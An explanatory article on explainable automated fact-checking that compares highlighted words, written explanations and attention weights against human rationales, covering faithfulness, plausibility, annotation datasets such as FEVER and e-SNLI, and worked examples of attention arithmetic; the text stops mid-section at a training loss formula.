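# Do AI Explanations Reflect Human Reasoning? Highlighted Words and Written Explanations Compared

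## Highlights, written explanations and three ways to judge them

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to assess whether claims are true. Professional fact-checkers can take hours or days to check a single claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*), and new claims appear faster than people can check them. The software mostly uses neural networks, which learn from examples and whose inner workings are hard to interpret. A journalist who calls a statement false has to persuade readers with reasons, but a program that returns only a verdict gives none. Researchers have therefore built systems that also return an explanation. Some highlight the words of a text that most influenced the verdict, and others write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Both kinds of explanation can look much like the reasons a person would give, but whether they reflect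 how the system reached its verdict is a separate and harder question.

### Checking a claim against evidence

Guo and colleagues divide the work into stages. A system picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence for them, and then verifies each claim against that evidence. Verification means predicting a verdict and producing an explanation that justifies it. The verdict is commonly "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information". "Supported" and "refuted" are safer words than "true" and "false", because the system usually doesn't check whether its evidence is true. If the evidence is an encyclopedia page with an error in it, a system can correctly return "supported" for a false claim.

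*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), a paper about a fact-checking system of the same name, gives an example about the film *No Country for Old Men*. The claim is that the film "was selected as the best of 2007 by the grave digger". The evidence is a sentence reporting that the American Film Institute put the film on its list for the year, and that the National Board of Review, an American body that gives annual film awards, chose it as the best of 2007. The verdict is "refuted". The human rationale, meaning the words that count as a person's grounds for the verdict, is "National Board of Review".

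The claim comes from the FEVER dataset, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues describe in *FEVER* (2018). Annotators produced its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then gave each claim one of the three verdicts and recorded the sentences that justified the verdict if the claim was supported or refuted.

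The refutation is less certain than it looks, because the evidence doesn't rule out that a grave digger also picked the film. Thorne and colleagues addressed this sort of gap by advising that "Shakira is Canadian" should get "not enough information" when the evidence only describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Anyone who refutes the film claim assumes that the evidence identifies the one selector the claim is about, which the text doesn't say. This assumption is a small part of the reasoning, but the forms of explanation differ in whether they can express it.

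### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and sorted the explanations into highlights, free text and structured explanations. A highlight is a subset of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that explains the verdict. A highlight for the film claim could look like this:

> … and the **National Board of Review** selected the film as the best of 2007.

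Highlights are usually based on a list of numbers. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes the most common kind of list as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), with one score for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input. The score aᵢ estimates how much token i mattered to the model's output, and the display highlights the tokens with the highest scores. Some methods take the scores from attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much one token contributes when the network processes another. Others delete or replace a token and measure how much the output changes.

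Many papers call the result a "rationale". Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight", because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the marks. They expect a highlight to be compact and sufficient, meaning that someone could predict the verdict from the marked text alone. Some researchers add that it should be comprehensive, including all the evidence for the verdict. The four marked words in the film example are compact but probably not sufficient, because a reader who saw only the claim and the phrase "National Board of Review" could not tell whether the Board had chosen the film or passed it over.

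A highlight does not show how the marked words lead to the verdict, so the reader has to work that out. Some methods provide part of this step by scoring pairs of phrases, one from the claim and one from the evidence. Sun illustrates the need for pairs with a FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Highlighting "Rodney", "California" and "USA" does not show which phrases in the claim and evidence correspond, but pairing "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County" does. In the film example, the natural pair is "the grave digger" and "National Board of Review". This pair shows the reader which phrases to compare, but not what relation between them produced the refutation.

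Some verdicts are hard to explain with highlights because they depend on something the text lacks. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention a dataset of online comments in which annotators judged whether each comment was a personal attack. When a comment was not an attack, the reason was that it contained nothing offensive, so there were no words to highlight. A verdict of "not enough information" poses much the same problem, since it often depends on a fact missing from the evidence.

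Free-text explanations, or written explanations, can use words that are not in the input. One for the film claim might read, "The National Board of Review, not the grave digger, selected the film as the best of 2007." A longer one could add the missing assumption that the claim and the evidence concern the same selection. An example that Wiegreffe and Marasović take from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, shows the advantage more clearly. In one sentence, a race dog runs on a track, and in the other, it runs around its yard. The written explanation of the contradiction is that yards do not usually contain race tracks. This fact appears in neither sentence, so no highlight could mark it. The same freedom means that written explanations are often vague or inconsistent, and their quality is harder to control.

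Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, is also free text. Sun treats it as a separate form because developers introduced it mainly to improve answers, and people only later began to read it as an explanation of those answers.

Structured explanations use natural language under constraints. Some are chains of facts leading to an answer, and others must use particular inference rules. The proofs in *ProoFVer*, for example, use natural logic, a way of reasoning directly on sentences by replacing phrases and recording how each replacement changes the meaning.

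Early explainable fact-checking relied heavily on highlights. Most of the systems surveyed in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) explained a verdict by extracting the parts of the input most relevant to it. Kotonya and Toni also distinguish interpretability, which means having a mechanism for analysing a model's decisions, from explainability, which means giving reasons for them. Attention weights can provide interpretability but remain unreadable to people without technical training. Showing the evidence is a basic justification, but Guo and colleagues consider it a weak one. They think a justification should also show how the system used the evidence and what assumptions or commonsense facts it relied on. A written explanation could meet that standard, but a highlight on the film evidence does not.

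### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation can be judged in three ways that are easily confused. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP), argued for separating two of them. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings or by calculating how much a highlight overlaps with the words that people marked. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Sun treats *usefulness*, which she calls utility, as a third measure of whether the explanation helps someone do something, such as make a more accurate decision.

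Suppose a model refutes the film claim because grave diggers do not give out film awards, and the evidence has no influence on its verdict. Suppose the system still highlights "National Board of Review", perhaps because its highlighting component learned to imitate human marks. The highlight is as plausible as it can be, because it matches the human rationale word for word, but it is unfaithful because it misrepresents how the model reached its verdict.

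The supposition is plausible. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT to give FEVER verdicts from the claim alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for choosing the same verdict every time. Much of its success seems to have come from the claims' phrasing. Annotators who altered sentences to make them false often used the same negations, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labelled "refuted".

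Models that do receive the evidence can exploit the same cues. Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and evidence so that every claim appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it, which meant the claim's wording gave no clue to the right answer. A BERT model that read both claim and evidence was 86.2% accurate on supported and refuted claims from FEVER but 58.3% accurate on the new pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

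Evidence still matters a lot on this dataset. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence added. More recent models can also bypass the evidence by using what they learned in training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that large language models can resolve many claims without any evidence. So even when a highlight on the evidence looks sensible, the evidence may not have affected that verdict.

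A faithful highlight for the model with the prejudice about grave diggers would mark "the grave digger" in the claim and leave the evidence blank. Few fact-checkers would accept that as grounds for a refutation, so the highlight is not very plausible. It could still be very useful to a developer, who would see at once that the model was not using the evidence. Krishna and colleagues argue that faithful explanations help developers find faults and help users dispute decisions.

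Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the output with the better-looking marks, and their performance improves. Yet by design the marked tokens have nothing to do with how the model decided. On the film claim, a correct refutation might come with marks on "Institute" and "film", and a wrong verdict with marks on the commas. The improvement in users' performance reflects a correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right.

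Plausible text can also do harm. Suppose the system had returned "supported" for the film claim and explained that the evidence confirms the film's selection as the best of 2007. That explanation reads well and matches the evidence, but it omits the only false part of the claim, and a reader in a hurry might accept the verdict because of it. Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

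The two properties also call for different tests. Asking people whether an explanation looks right can only measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring faithfulness against human-provided answers, because such answers reflect what people think the model *should* do, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should show the mistake. Sun adds that a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions.

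### What agreement with human reasons can show

Suppose a model refutes the film claim and highlights "National Board of Review", exactly the words in the human rationale. This agreement shows only that the model and the human marked the same words. The highlight is faithful if those words also determined the model's verdict. An explanation is evidence that the model reasons as people do only if it is both plausible and faithful. A plausible explanation whose faithfulness is unknown shows only that the model can produce reasons people accept.

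A written explanation that sounds human is only weak evidence that a model reasons as people do. A model that did would presumably give human-sounding reasons, but so would many others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on human explanations, writes a justification after the model has made its decision. Such a component can write acceptable sentences about the National Board of Review however the model reached its verdict, so its output does little to distinguish a model that compared the two names from one that never used the evidence.

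The same caution applies when the text comes before the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025), a paper on the intermediate text that language models write, acknowledges that this text often reads like a logical derivation and may set out a valid path to the solution. But the model may have computed the answer in a different way, and the text can leave out factors that affected the answer. A correct argument for refuting the film claim therefore doesn't guarantee that the model refuted it for that reason.

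Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and a more faithful explanation supports a stronger inference. Every explanation loses information because it simplifies the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

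How much a match can show also depends on how much the explanation expresses. If a highlight on "National Board of Review" is both plausible and faithful, the model and the person relied on the same words, but they may have used them differently. The person noticed that the Board is not the grave digger, while the model might treat any organisation missing from the claim as a sign of refutation, and the highlight can't rule this out. A written explanation can spell out the comparison, so a faithful match would reveal far more about the reasoning. However, the faithfulness of a written explanation is harder to test. A researcher can delete highlighted words from the input and see whether the verdict changes, but, as Sun observes, a written explanation offers nothing comparable to delete.

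## How human reasoning is recorded, and the limits of the record

To measure how closely a system's explanation matches human reasons, researchers need a record of those reasons. Annotators can mark the words they relied on or write out their reasons. Researchers can also recover reasons from the edits people made when writing a claim, or from published professional fact-checks. These records preserve different information, so an explanation can match one closely and another poorly.

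### Marked words

Marking is the simplest method. Annotators read a text and mark the words or sentences that justify its label (in fact-checking, its verdict). What they mark depends on the instructions. Tan (2021) points out in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that asking why a text has its label is too open-ended to get useful answers, so researchers usually ask something narrower. In one collection of film reviews, annotators marked the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while in another they marked all the words that reflected the sentiment. A long, admiring review might get three marks under the first instruction and thirty under the second. FEVER's annotators had to ask themselves whether the sentences they selected would, on their own, give them strong reason to believe the claim true or false. Because they selected whole sentences,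 their record for the film claim does not single out the words "National Board of Review".

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for systems that highlight their evidence, shows how much the instructions to annotators matter. Many existing marks were enough to justify a label but left out other evidence for it, so the team hired people to mark everything relevant in some of the texts. In the validation data for film reviews, the original annotations covered about 7% of the text and the exhaustive ones 19%. For reports of clinical trials, the shares were 1.4% and 4.5%. A system that highlights all the relevant evidence would appear to highlight too much if it were compared with the original marks, even though it would match the exhaustive ones. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that typical instructions encourage short, sufficient highlights rather than complete ones.

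### Written reasons

The best-known collection of written reasons, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), comes from natural language inference. In it, 6,325 crowd workers explained the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. Each worker saw two sentences and was told the existing label, which was that the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The worker then highlighted the words that seemed essential to that label and wrote an explanation using them. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one worker explained the contradiction by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

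Some of the patterns in this record come from the rules of the task. In their explanations, workers had to reuse at least half of the words they had highlighted, spelled the same way, and add some they had not highlighted. For a contradiction, they had to highlight something in both sentences. When the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, they could highlight words only in the second, even if their own reason depended on the first. Software rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also searched for empty formulas, such as "Just because [one sentence] doesn't mean [the other]", and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that resembled them.

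Even so, when the researchers graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand, they found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for pairs in which one sentence followed from the other, partly because workers often repeated a sentence when the inference seemed too obvious to explain. In an example Tan gives, the first sentence is about men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the second is that men are attending a festival. The recorded explanation is "The men are attending the festival."

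People also explain the same pair in very different words, which makes written reasons hard to use as a standard. Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each test pair and compared the third with the other two using BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared words and phrases. The human explanations scored 22.51, and one of the researchers' systems scored 22.40. But when the researchers read a sample of the system's explanations for correctly labelled pairs, they judged only about 35% correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers who evaluate systems on e-SNLI usually draw 50 to 100 human explanations at random and compare them with the system's by hand.

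### Edit logs and published fact-checks

The human rationale for the film claim, "National Board of Review", comes instead from the edit that produced the claim. Thorne and colleagues gave FEVER's claim writers six ways to alter a fact from Wikipedia: paraphrasing it, negating it, making it more general, making it more specific, and replacing a name or relation with either a similar or a dissimilar one. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, later released annotations linking the finished claims to the original facts. Krishna and colleagues compared each claim with its original fact and took the words that the writer had removed. They used those words as the human rationale if they formed a single phrase and appeared in the evidence, which produced rationales for 300 claims.

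The rationale for the film claim comes from an edit. A claim writer apparently replaced the National Board of Review with a grave digger, and the deleted words became the human standard. Nobody had to read the evidence and say why it refuted the claim. This method is precise and doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own thinking. It can also supply a rationale when the verdict is "not enough information". In one such claim, Prague Castle "feeds" over 1.8 million visitors a year, and the rationale is "attracts", the word the writer removed. But the method assumes that a fact-checker would give the writer's change as the reason for the verdict. That is reasonable for a swapped name and less certain for a claim that someone has reworded or made more general.

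AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Annotators used the published fact-checks to write the questions that someone checking each claim would need to answer. They then found answers on the web and wrote a short justification of the verdict. For the film claim, the questions might be "Which organisation selected the film as the best of 2007?" and "Is there any record of a grave digger selecting it?" This record divides the reasoning into steps and shows which source supports each one. However, the annotator reconstructed those steps from an article that a professional wrote after the investigation had finished.

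### What fact-checkers say about their reasoning

Professional fact-checkers describe work that is broader and messier than these records capture. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each and asked them to talk through a claim they had recently checked. Finding and judging evidence was the core of their job. They wanted primary sources such as court documents, official statements, raw data and original recordings, and one avoided news articles because they add interpretation. Interviewees also described checking a source's methods, whether it covered the right period, and whether anyone had modified it. When they couldn't find the information they needed, they contacted experts.

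Little of this appears in FEVER, where the evidence comes from Wikipedia and the annotators took it as given. A professional might start by asking whether the National Board of Review's own records confirm the award, but a highlight on "National Board of Review" can match the human rationale perfectly without including that question.

The interviewees found it harder to explain how they got from the evidence to a verdict. Several struggled to describe their reasoning, and one referred to instinct. Another said that after almost six years in the job his mind processed misinformation quickly, and he wasn't sure how to explain it. When the interviewers pressed them, they pointed to the evidence. More than one person often decided the verdict. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team had to agree before an article appeared.

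The published explanation is tidier than the research. All ten interviewees wanted readers to be able to repeat the check, so they included links to their sources and tools, but they acknowledged that the article left out some of their steps. One called research "chaotic" and said that the article had to proceed step by step. Another said that the team kept working on an article until the numbered arguments in its summary together justified the verdict. Three interviewees had stopped checking some claims because there was too little information, so a dataset built from published fact-checks will underrepresent such claims.

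Ten interviews, all in English, are a small sample, although the last two produced no new themes. Warren and colleagues also warn that self-reports are subjective. This matters little for the claim that articles simplify the research, since the interviewees were admitting something that makes their work look less orderly.

### Scoring the overlap between two sets of marks

Marked words are much easier to score than interviews or written reasons. Suppose a person marks "National Board of Review" in the film evidence and a system marks "Board of Review selected". Each has marked four words, and three of them coincide. *Precision* is the share of the system's words that the person also marked, which is 3/4. *Recall* is the share of the person's words that the system also marked, which is also 3/4. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

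F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.75

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a system can't get a good score by marking everything. If it marked the whole clause "the National Board of Review selected the film as the best of 2007", recall would be 1, but precision would be 4/13 and F1 would fall to 0.47. Yet the longer highlight is arguably the better explanation, because a reader who saw it next to the claim could work out the verdict, which they couldn't do from the four words alone. Token F1 also gives every word the same weight, so missing "of" lowers the score as much as missing "Board".

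DeYoung and colleagues use two other overlap scores in ERASER. *Intersection over union* divides the number of words that both the person and the method marked by the number that either marked. In the film example this is 3/5, or 0.6. They count a highlighted phrase as a match if this score exceeds 0.5, and then calculate an F1 score from the matches. The thirteen-word clause would score 4/13, or 0.31, and count as a complete miss. For methods that give each word a score instead of selecting a set, they vary the cut-off for highlighting, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. A method scores higher if it ranks the human-marked words above the others. ERASER measures faithfulness separately, without using human marks.

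The benchmark brings together seven datasets in a common format. Their average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to almost 4,800 in Evidence Inference, a collection of clinical trial reports. DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement on six of the datasets with token F1 and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They could not calculate agreement for Evidence Inference because they had only one exhaustive annotation per document.

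| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Token F1 | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions from Wikipedia | 0.618 | 0.617 | 199 |
| CoS-E | Answer multiple-choice questions using common sense | 0.619 | 0.654 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive | 0.712 | 0.799 | 96 |
| MultiRC | Answer questions that need several sentences | 0.728 | 0.749 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | Label the relation between two sentences | 0.743 | 0.799 | 9,807 |
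| FEVER | Support or refute a claim | 0.854 | 0.871 | 24 |

On BoolQ, a system with a token F1 of 0.62 would agree with the human standard about as well as an individual annotator does, even though 0.62 looks low compared with a perfect score of 1.

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better, but some of the scores are inflated. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, each annotator was compared with a majority that their own marks helped to form. The FEVER score is the highest, but it is based on 24 documents and measures agreement on whole sentences. Two people can agree that the sentence about the National Board of Review settles the film claim without agreeing on which words in it matter.

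### How much annotators disagree

Agreement is much lower when people choose their own labels and the sentences are harder. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) collected at least ten responses to each of 122 sentence pairs. Annotators chose a label, or several if unsure, explained the choice in writing, and highlighted the words most important to the explanation. Agreement on the highlights averaged 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among annotators who had chosen the same label, it was only slightly higher, between 0.25 and 0.31.

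These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in ordinary tasks. Jiang and colleagues chose most of the pairs because people were known to label them differently. Their interface also let annotators highlight whole clauses by dragging, and another study they cite found that agreement rose when people had to click each word separately. But annotators in that study still agreed little on which words to highlight for the sentiment of texts (an alpha of only 0.3), even though they almost always agreed about the sentiment.

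People's highlights do not closely match their own written explanations. On average, explanations mentioned 57% of the words the annotator had highlighted, although annotators were told to highlight words that their explanation referred to. Some of the gap comes from annotators who highlighted a whole clause but discussed only a few words of it. A low overlap between a system's highlights and a person's therefore might not mean that the system missed the person's reason. Highlights and explanations would look more consistent in e-SNLI, but its rules required workers to reuse half of their highlighted words.

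In one example, the first sentence describes a metaphor devised by a manipulator, and the second says that the manipulator created the simile. Three annotators all highlighted "metaphor" and "simile" but chose three different labels. One thought that every metaphor is a kind of simile, so the second sentence follows. Another thought that they are different things, so the sentences conflict. The third thought that the manipulator could have created a simile as well. A system that highlighted the same two words would match all three annotators' highlights but could agree with the reasoning of at most one.

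In 16 of the 122 pairs, people chose the same label for different reasons. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter in the first sentence and sick of summer in the second. One annotator saw a contradiction because the sentences name different seasons. Another reasoned that a person who hates winter because everything looks dead must love summer. If a dataset has only one explanation per item, as many do, a system that gives the other annotator's reason will appear wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the variety of words levelled off after about five explanations per item, so they suggest that number as a compromise between diversity and cost.

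### Whether people know their own reasons

Even a complete and unanimous record might not show how people reached their verdicts. Tan separates *evidence*, the parts of a text that support a label, from *proximal mechanism*, an account of how they support it. Marks provide only evidence. Written reasons can provide a mechanism but always leave some of it out. Tan's example is the claim that 1997 was the year the album *No Way Out* was released, checked against a sentence stating that "it" came out on July 1, 1997. A good written reason would be that "it" refers to the album and that the date is its release date. This leaves out the step that 1997 is a year, which readers don't need spelled out. A system that spelled out every step would match this record less well than one that skipped the same steps as the annotator.

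Tan also draws on the argument, from work in psychology, that explaining takes a deeper understanding than predicting. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why in any detail. Likewise, a person may recognise that a claim is false but be unable to say how they knew, much as some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees described. People can also write explanations for wrong labels, so a person's giving a reason is not evidence that the reason is valid.

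A more serious problem is that people may misreport their own reasons without knowing it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to the causes of their judgements and instead report causes that seem plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position as a reason. Tan cites a later study of admissions decisions in which people justified race-based preferences by pointing to legitimate information about the candidates.

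Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a version of this in 2005, which they called choice blindness. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants missed most of the switches and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been reasons for their original choice.

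Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task or report immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when the experimenter asks for reasons, or about something the person never noticed, because the person then has to infer an answer. On this view, the shoppers' reports failed because the experimenters asked them for a cause they had never noticed. Their failure doesn't show that someone working through a problem aloud would misdescribe the steps.

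The records used to evaluate AI explanations mostly do not meet these conditions. The e-SNLI workers explained labels that other people had chosen, so they had no decision of their own to report. Warren and colleagues' interviewees were recalling past investigations. Jiang and colleagues came closest, since their annotators explained labels they had just chosen, but the researchers still asked for reasons and told the annotators to include new information. The FEVER edit logs are free of misreporting because the claim writers were not explaining anything, but for the same reason the logs do not show how anyone would check the claim.

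This matters less if the aim is to justify a verdict than if it is to reproduce human thought. An annotator's reason for refuting the film claim can be good even if the annotator first dismissed the claim because a grave digger sounded absurd. But a system that gives the same reason matches the annotator's justification, which may not be how the annotator reached the verdict.

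## How attention becomes highlighting, and how well it matches the words people choose

Attention weights are a convenient source of scores for a highlight because the network already computes them. Six of the ten explainable fact-checkers that Kotonya and Toni listed in 2020 took their explanations from attention. But a network produces many sets of weights, and the designer has to decide which to show and how. Those decisions can make a highlight look more or less human without changing the model.

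### From weights to a highlight

BERT and most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer updates the vector (list of numbers) that represents a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and attention sets the proportions of the mixture. The network computes three vectors for every token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares one token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token i to get the attention weights:

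aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here q·kᵢ is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. This operation is called softmax. The network then uses the weights to add up the values:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

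Suppose a model is checking the claim that *No Country for Old Men* "was selected as the best of 2007 by the grave digger". BERT-style models put a special token at the start of the input and base the verdict on that token's final vector, so the query comes from that token. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only four words of the evidence and vectors with four entries, so √d is 2. All the numbers are invented, and the query is (2, 1, 0, 1).

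| Word | Key | q·k | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| Review | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| selected | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| film | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

If the first entries of the four values are 2, 1, −1 and 0, the first entry of the output is 0.64 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 − 0.09 × 1 + 0.03 × 0, or about 1.4. A highlight normally shows only the weights, although the output also depends on the values.

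The designer then needs a cut-off. Marking every word with a weight above 0.2 highlights "Board" and "Review", which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 2/4 and a token F1 of 0.67 against the human rationale, "National Board of Review". Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 for the same model adds "selected" and reduces token F1 to 0.57.

Each layer also has several attention *heads*, each with its own queries, keys, values and weights. Suppose a second head gives "Board" and "Review" 0.10 each, "selected" 0.20 and "film" 0.60. Averaging the two heads gives "Board" 0.37, "film" 0.32, "Review" 0.17 and "selected" 0.15. A display of the top two words would then mark "Board" and "film", though they were not the top two in either head.

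The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 144 sets of weights for every query. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used the start token's query in the final layer, averaged three of the 12 heads, and marked the words above a threshold. Nothing in the formula makes these choices better than others, such as using the queries of all the words in the claim or combining the layers.

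### Why current language models are harder to read this way

Larger models have many more heads. LLaMA-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 sets of attention weights for every query. Some heads track grammar or position and have little to do with the verdict, so averaging all the heads can obscure the informative ones.

Much of the weight also falls on tokens that explain nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to assign its full weight even when no token is relevant. In BERT models trained on natural language inference, Stacey and colleagues found that a full stop received the most attention in 18% of sentence pairs. Punctuation and determiners such as "a" and "the" together took 28.5% of the start token's attention, slightly more than nouns. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that large language models put much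 of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. A designer can drop such tokens and rescale the rest, but if the first token holds 90% of the weight, the highlight then depends on differences within the remaining 10%.

A language model that writes a chain of thought before its verdict can attend to its own sentences as well as the evidence when it produces that verdict. Highlights on the evidence would leave out its attention to those sentences, and highlighting the sentences would show only that the model had used something it wrote earlier.

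Companies keep the weights of many widely used models private. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, compared fact-checkers that included two such models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ruled out gradient-based explanation methods for their main experiments because those methods require access to a model's internals. Using attention requires the same access. The researchers instead removed pieces of evidence and observed how the output changed.

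### Fact-checkers built to display attention

*DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) built attention into a fact-checker. The system searches the web for articles about a claim and takes a relevant 100-word snippet from each. It averages the vectors of the claim's words and combines the result with the vector of each word in the snippet. A small layer turns each combination into a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The system uses these weights to average its representations of the snippet's words, then judges the claim from that average and information about the sources. Finally, it averages its judgements across articles. It shows readers each snippet with the words shaded, using darker shades for larger weights.

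Attention improved the verdicts only slightly. On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, adding attention to the basic model raised the area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates true claims from false ones, from 0.83 to 0.85. On claims from PolitiFact, another fact-checking site, it rose from 0.70 to 0.72. A model without attention could therefore reach mostly similar verdicts, but it would have no attention weights to display.

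The published examples look sensible, but some of the highlighted words are not reasons. In one example, Senator Barbara Boxer claims that her opponent Carly Fiorina's plan "would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare". DeClarE rejected the claim, and Popat and colleagues point to the highlighted words "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" in a *New York Times* article. "Barely true" was one of PolitiFact's ratings at the time, and the snippet quotes PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair. The researchers had removed PolitiFact's own pages from the data, but the news coverage repeated its verdict. The highlighted words show that someone else doubted the claim, whereas a person asked why it is doubtful would more likely mention the grounds given in the same snippet, that Fiorina had said little about either programme. Popat and colleagues did not test whether people would have chosen the same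 words.

Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019) asked people to evaluate the comments selected by *dEFEND*, a system that classifies news stories as real or fake using their text and readers' comments on social media. dEFEND scores how closely each sentence relates to each comment, uses these scores to compute attention weights for both, and displays the sentences and comments with the most weight. For each of 50 fake stories, three crowd workers compared dEFEND's top five comments with those of an older attention-based system. dEFEND's list received 98 of the 150 votes. Workers also rated how well each comment explained why the story was fake. On NDCG, a score out of 1 that rewards putting the best-rated items first, dEFEND averaged 0.71 and the older system 0.55.

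These ratings show that workers preferred dEFEND's selection to another system's, but not that they would have picked those comments themselves. For sentences in the stories, Shu and colleagues compared dEFEND with ClaimBuster, a program that estimates whether a sentence is worth checking, so that part of the evaluation didn't compare dEFEND directly with human judgments.

One of their examples also shows how small the differences between weights can be. The example is a story that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. The comment with the highest weight, 0.0160, was an objection that a president has no power to do that. A comment about bribery that the researchers considered explanatory had a weight of 0.0086, and one they considered unrelated had 0.0080. Shu and colleagues present this as a success because the order is right, but a slightly different cut-off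 would also have shown readers the unrelated comment.

The more recent system in *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers* (Bussotti and Papotti, 2025) uses a small classifier to select evidence based on a transformer's attention, rather than relying on attention alone. The transformer receives a claim and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence. For each piece of evidence, the system computes the average attention between that piece and the claim (or the whole input) in every head of every layer, then divides these averages by the same measure for the claim. The classifier combines the results and labels the piece useful or noise. For example, if the claim is that Obama was born in the US, the classifier should label the sentences that he was born in Hawaii and that Hawaii is in the US as useful, and a sentence about his election in 2008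 as noise.

The classifier and the fact-checker train together:

total loss = verdict loss + γ × evidence loss

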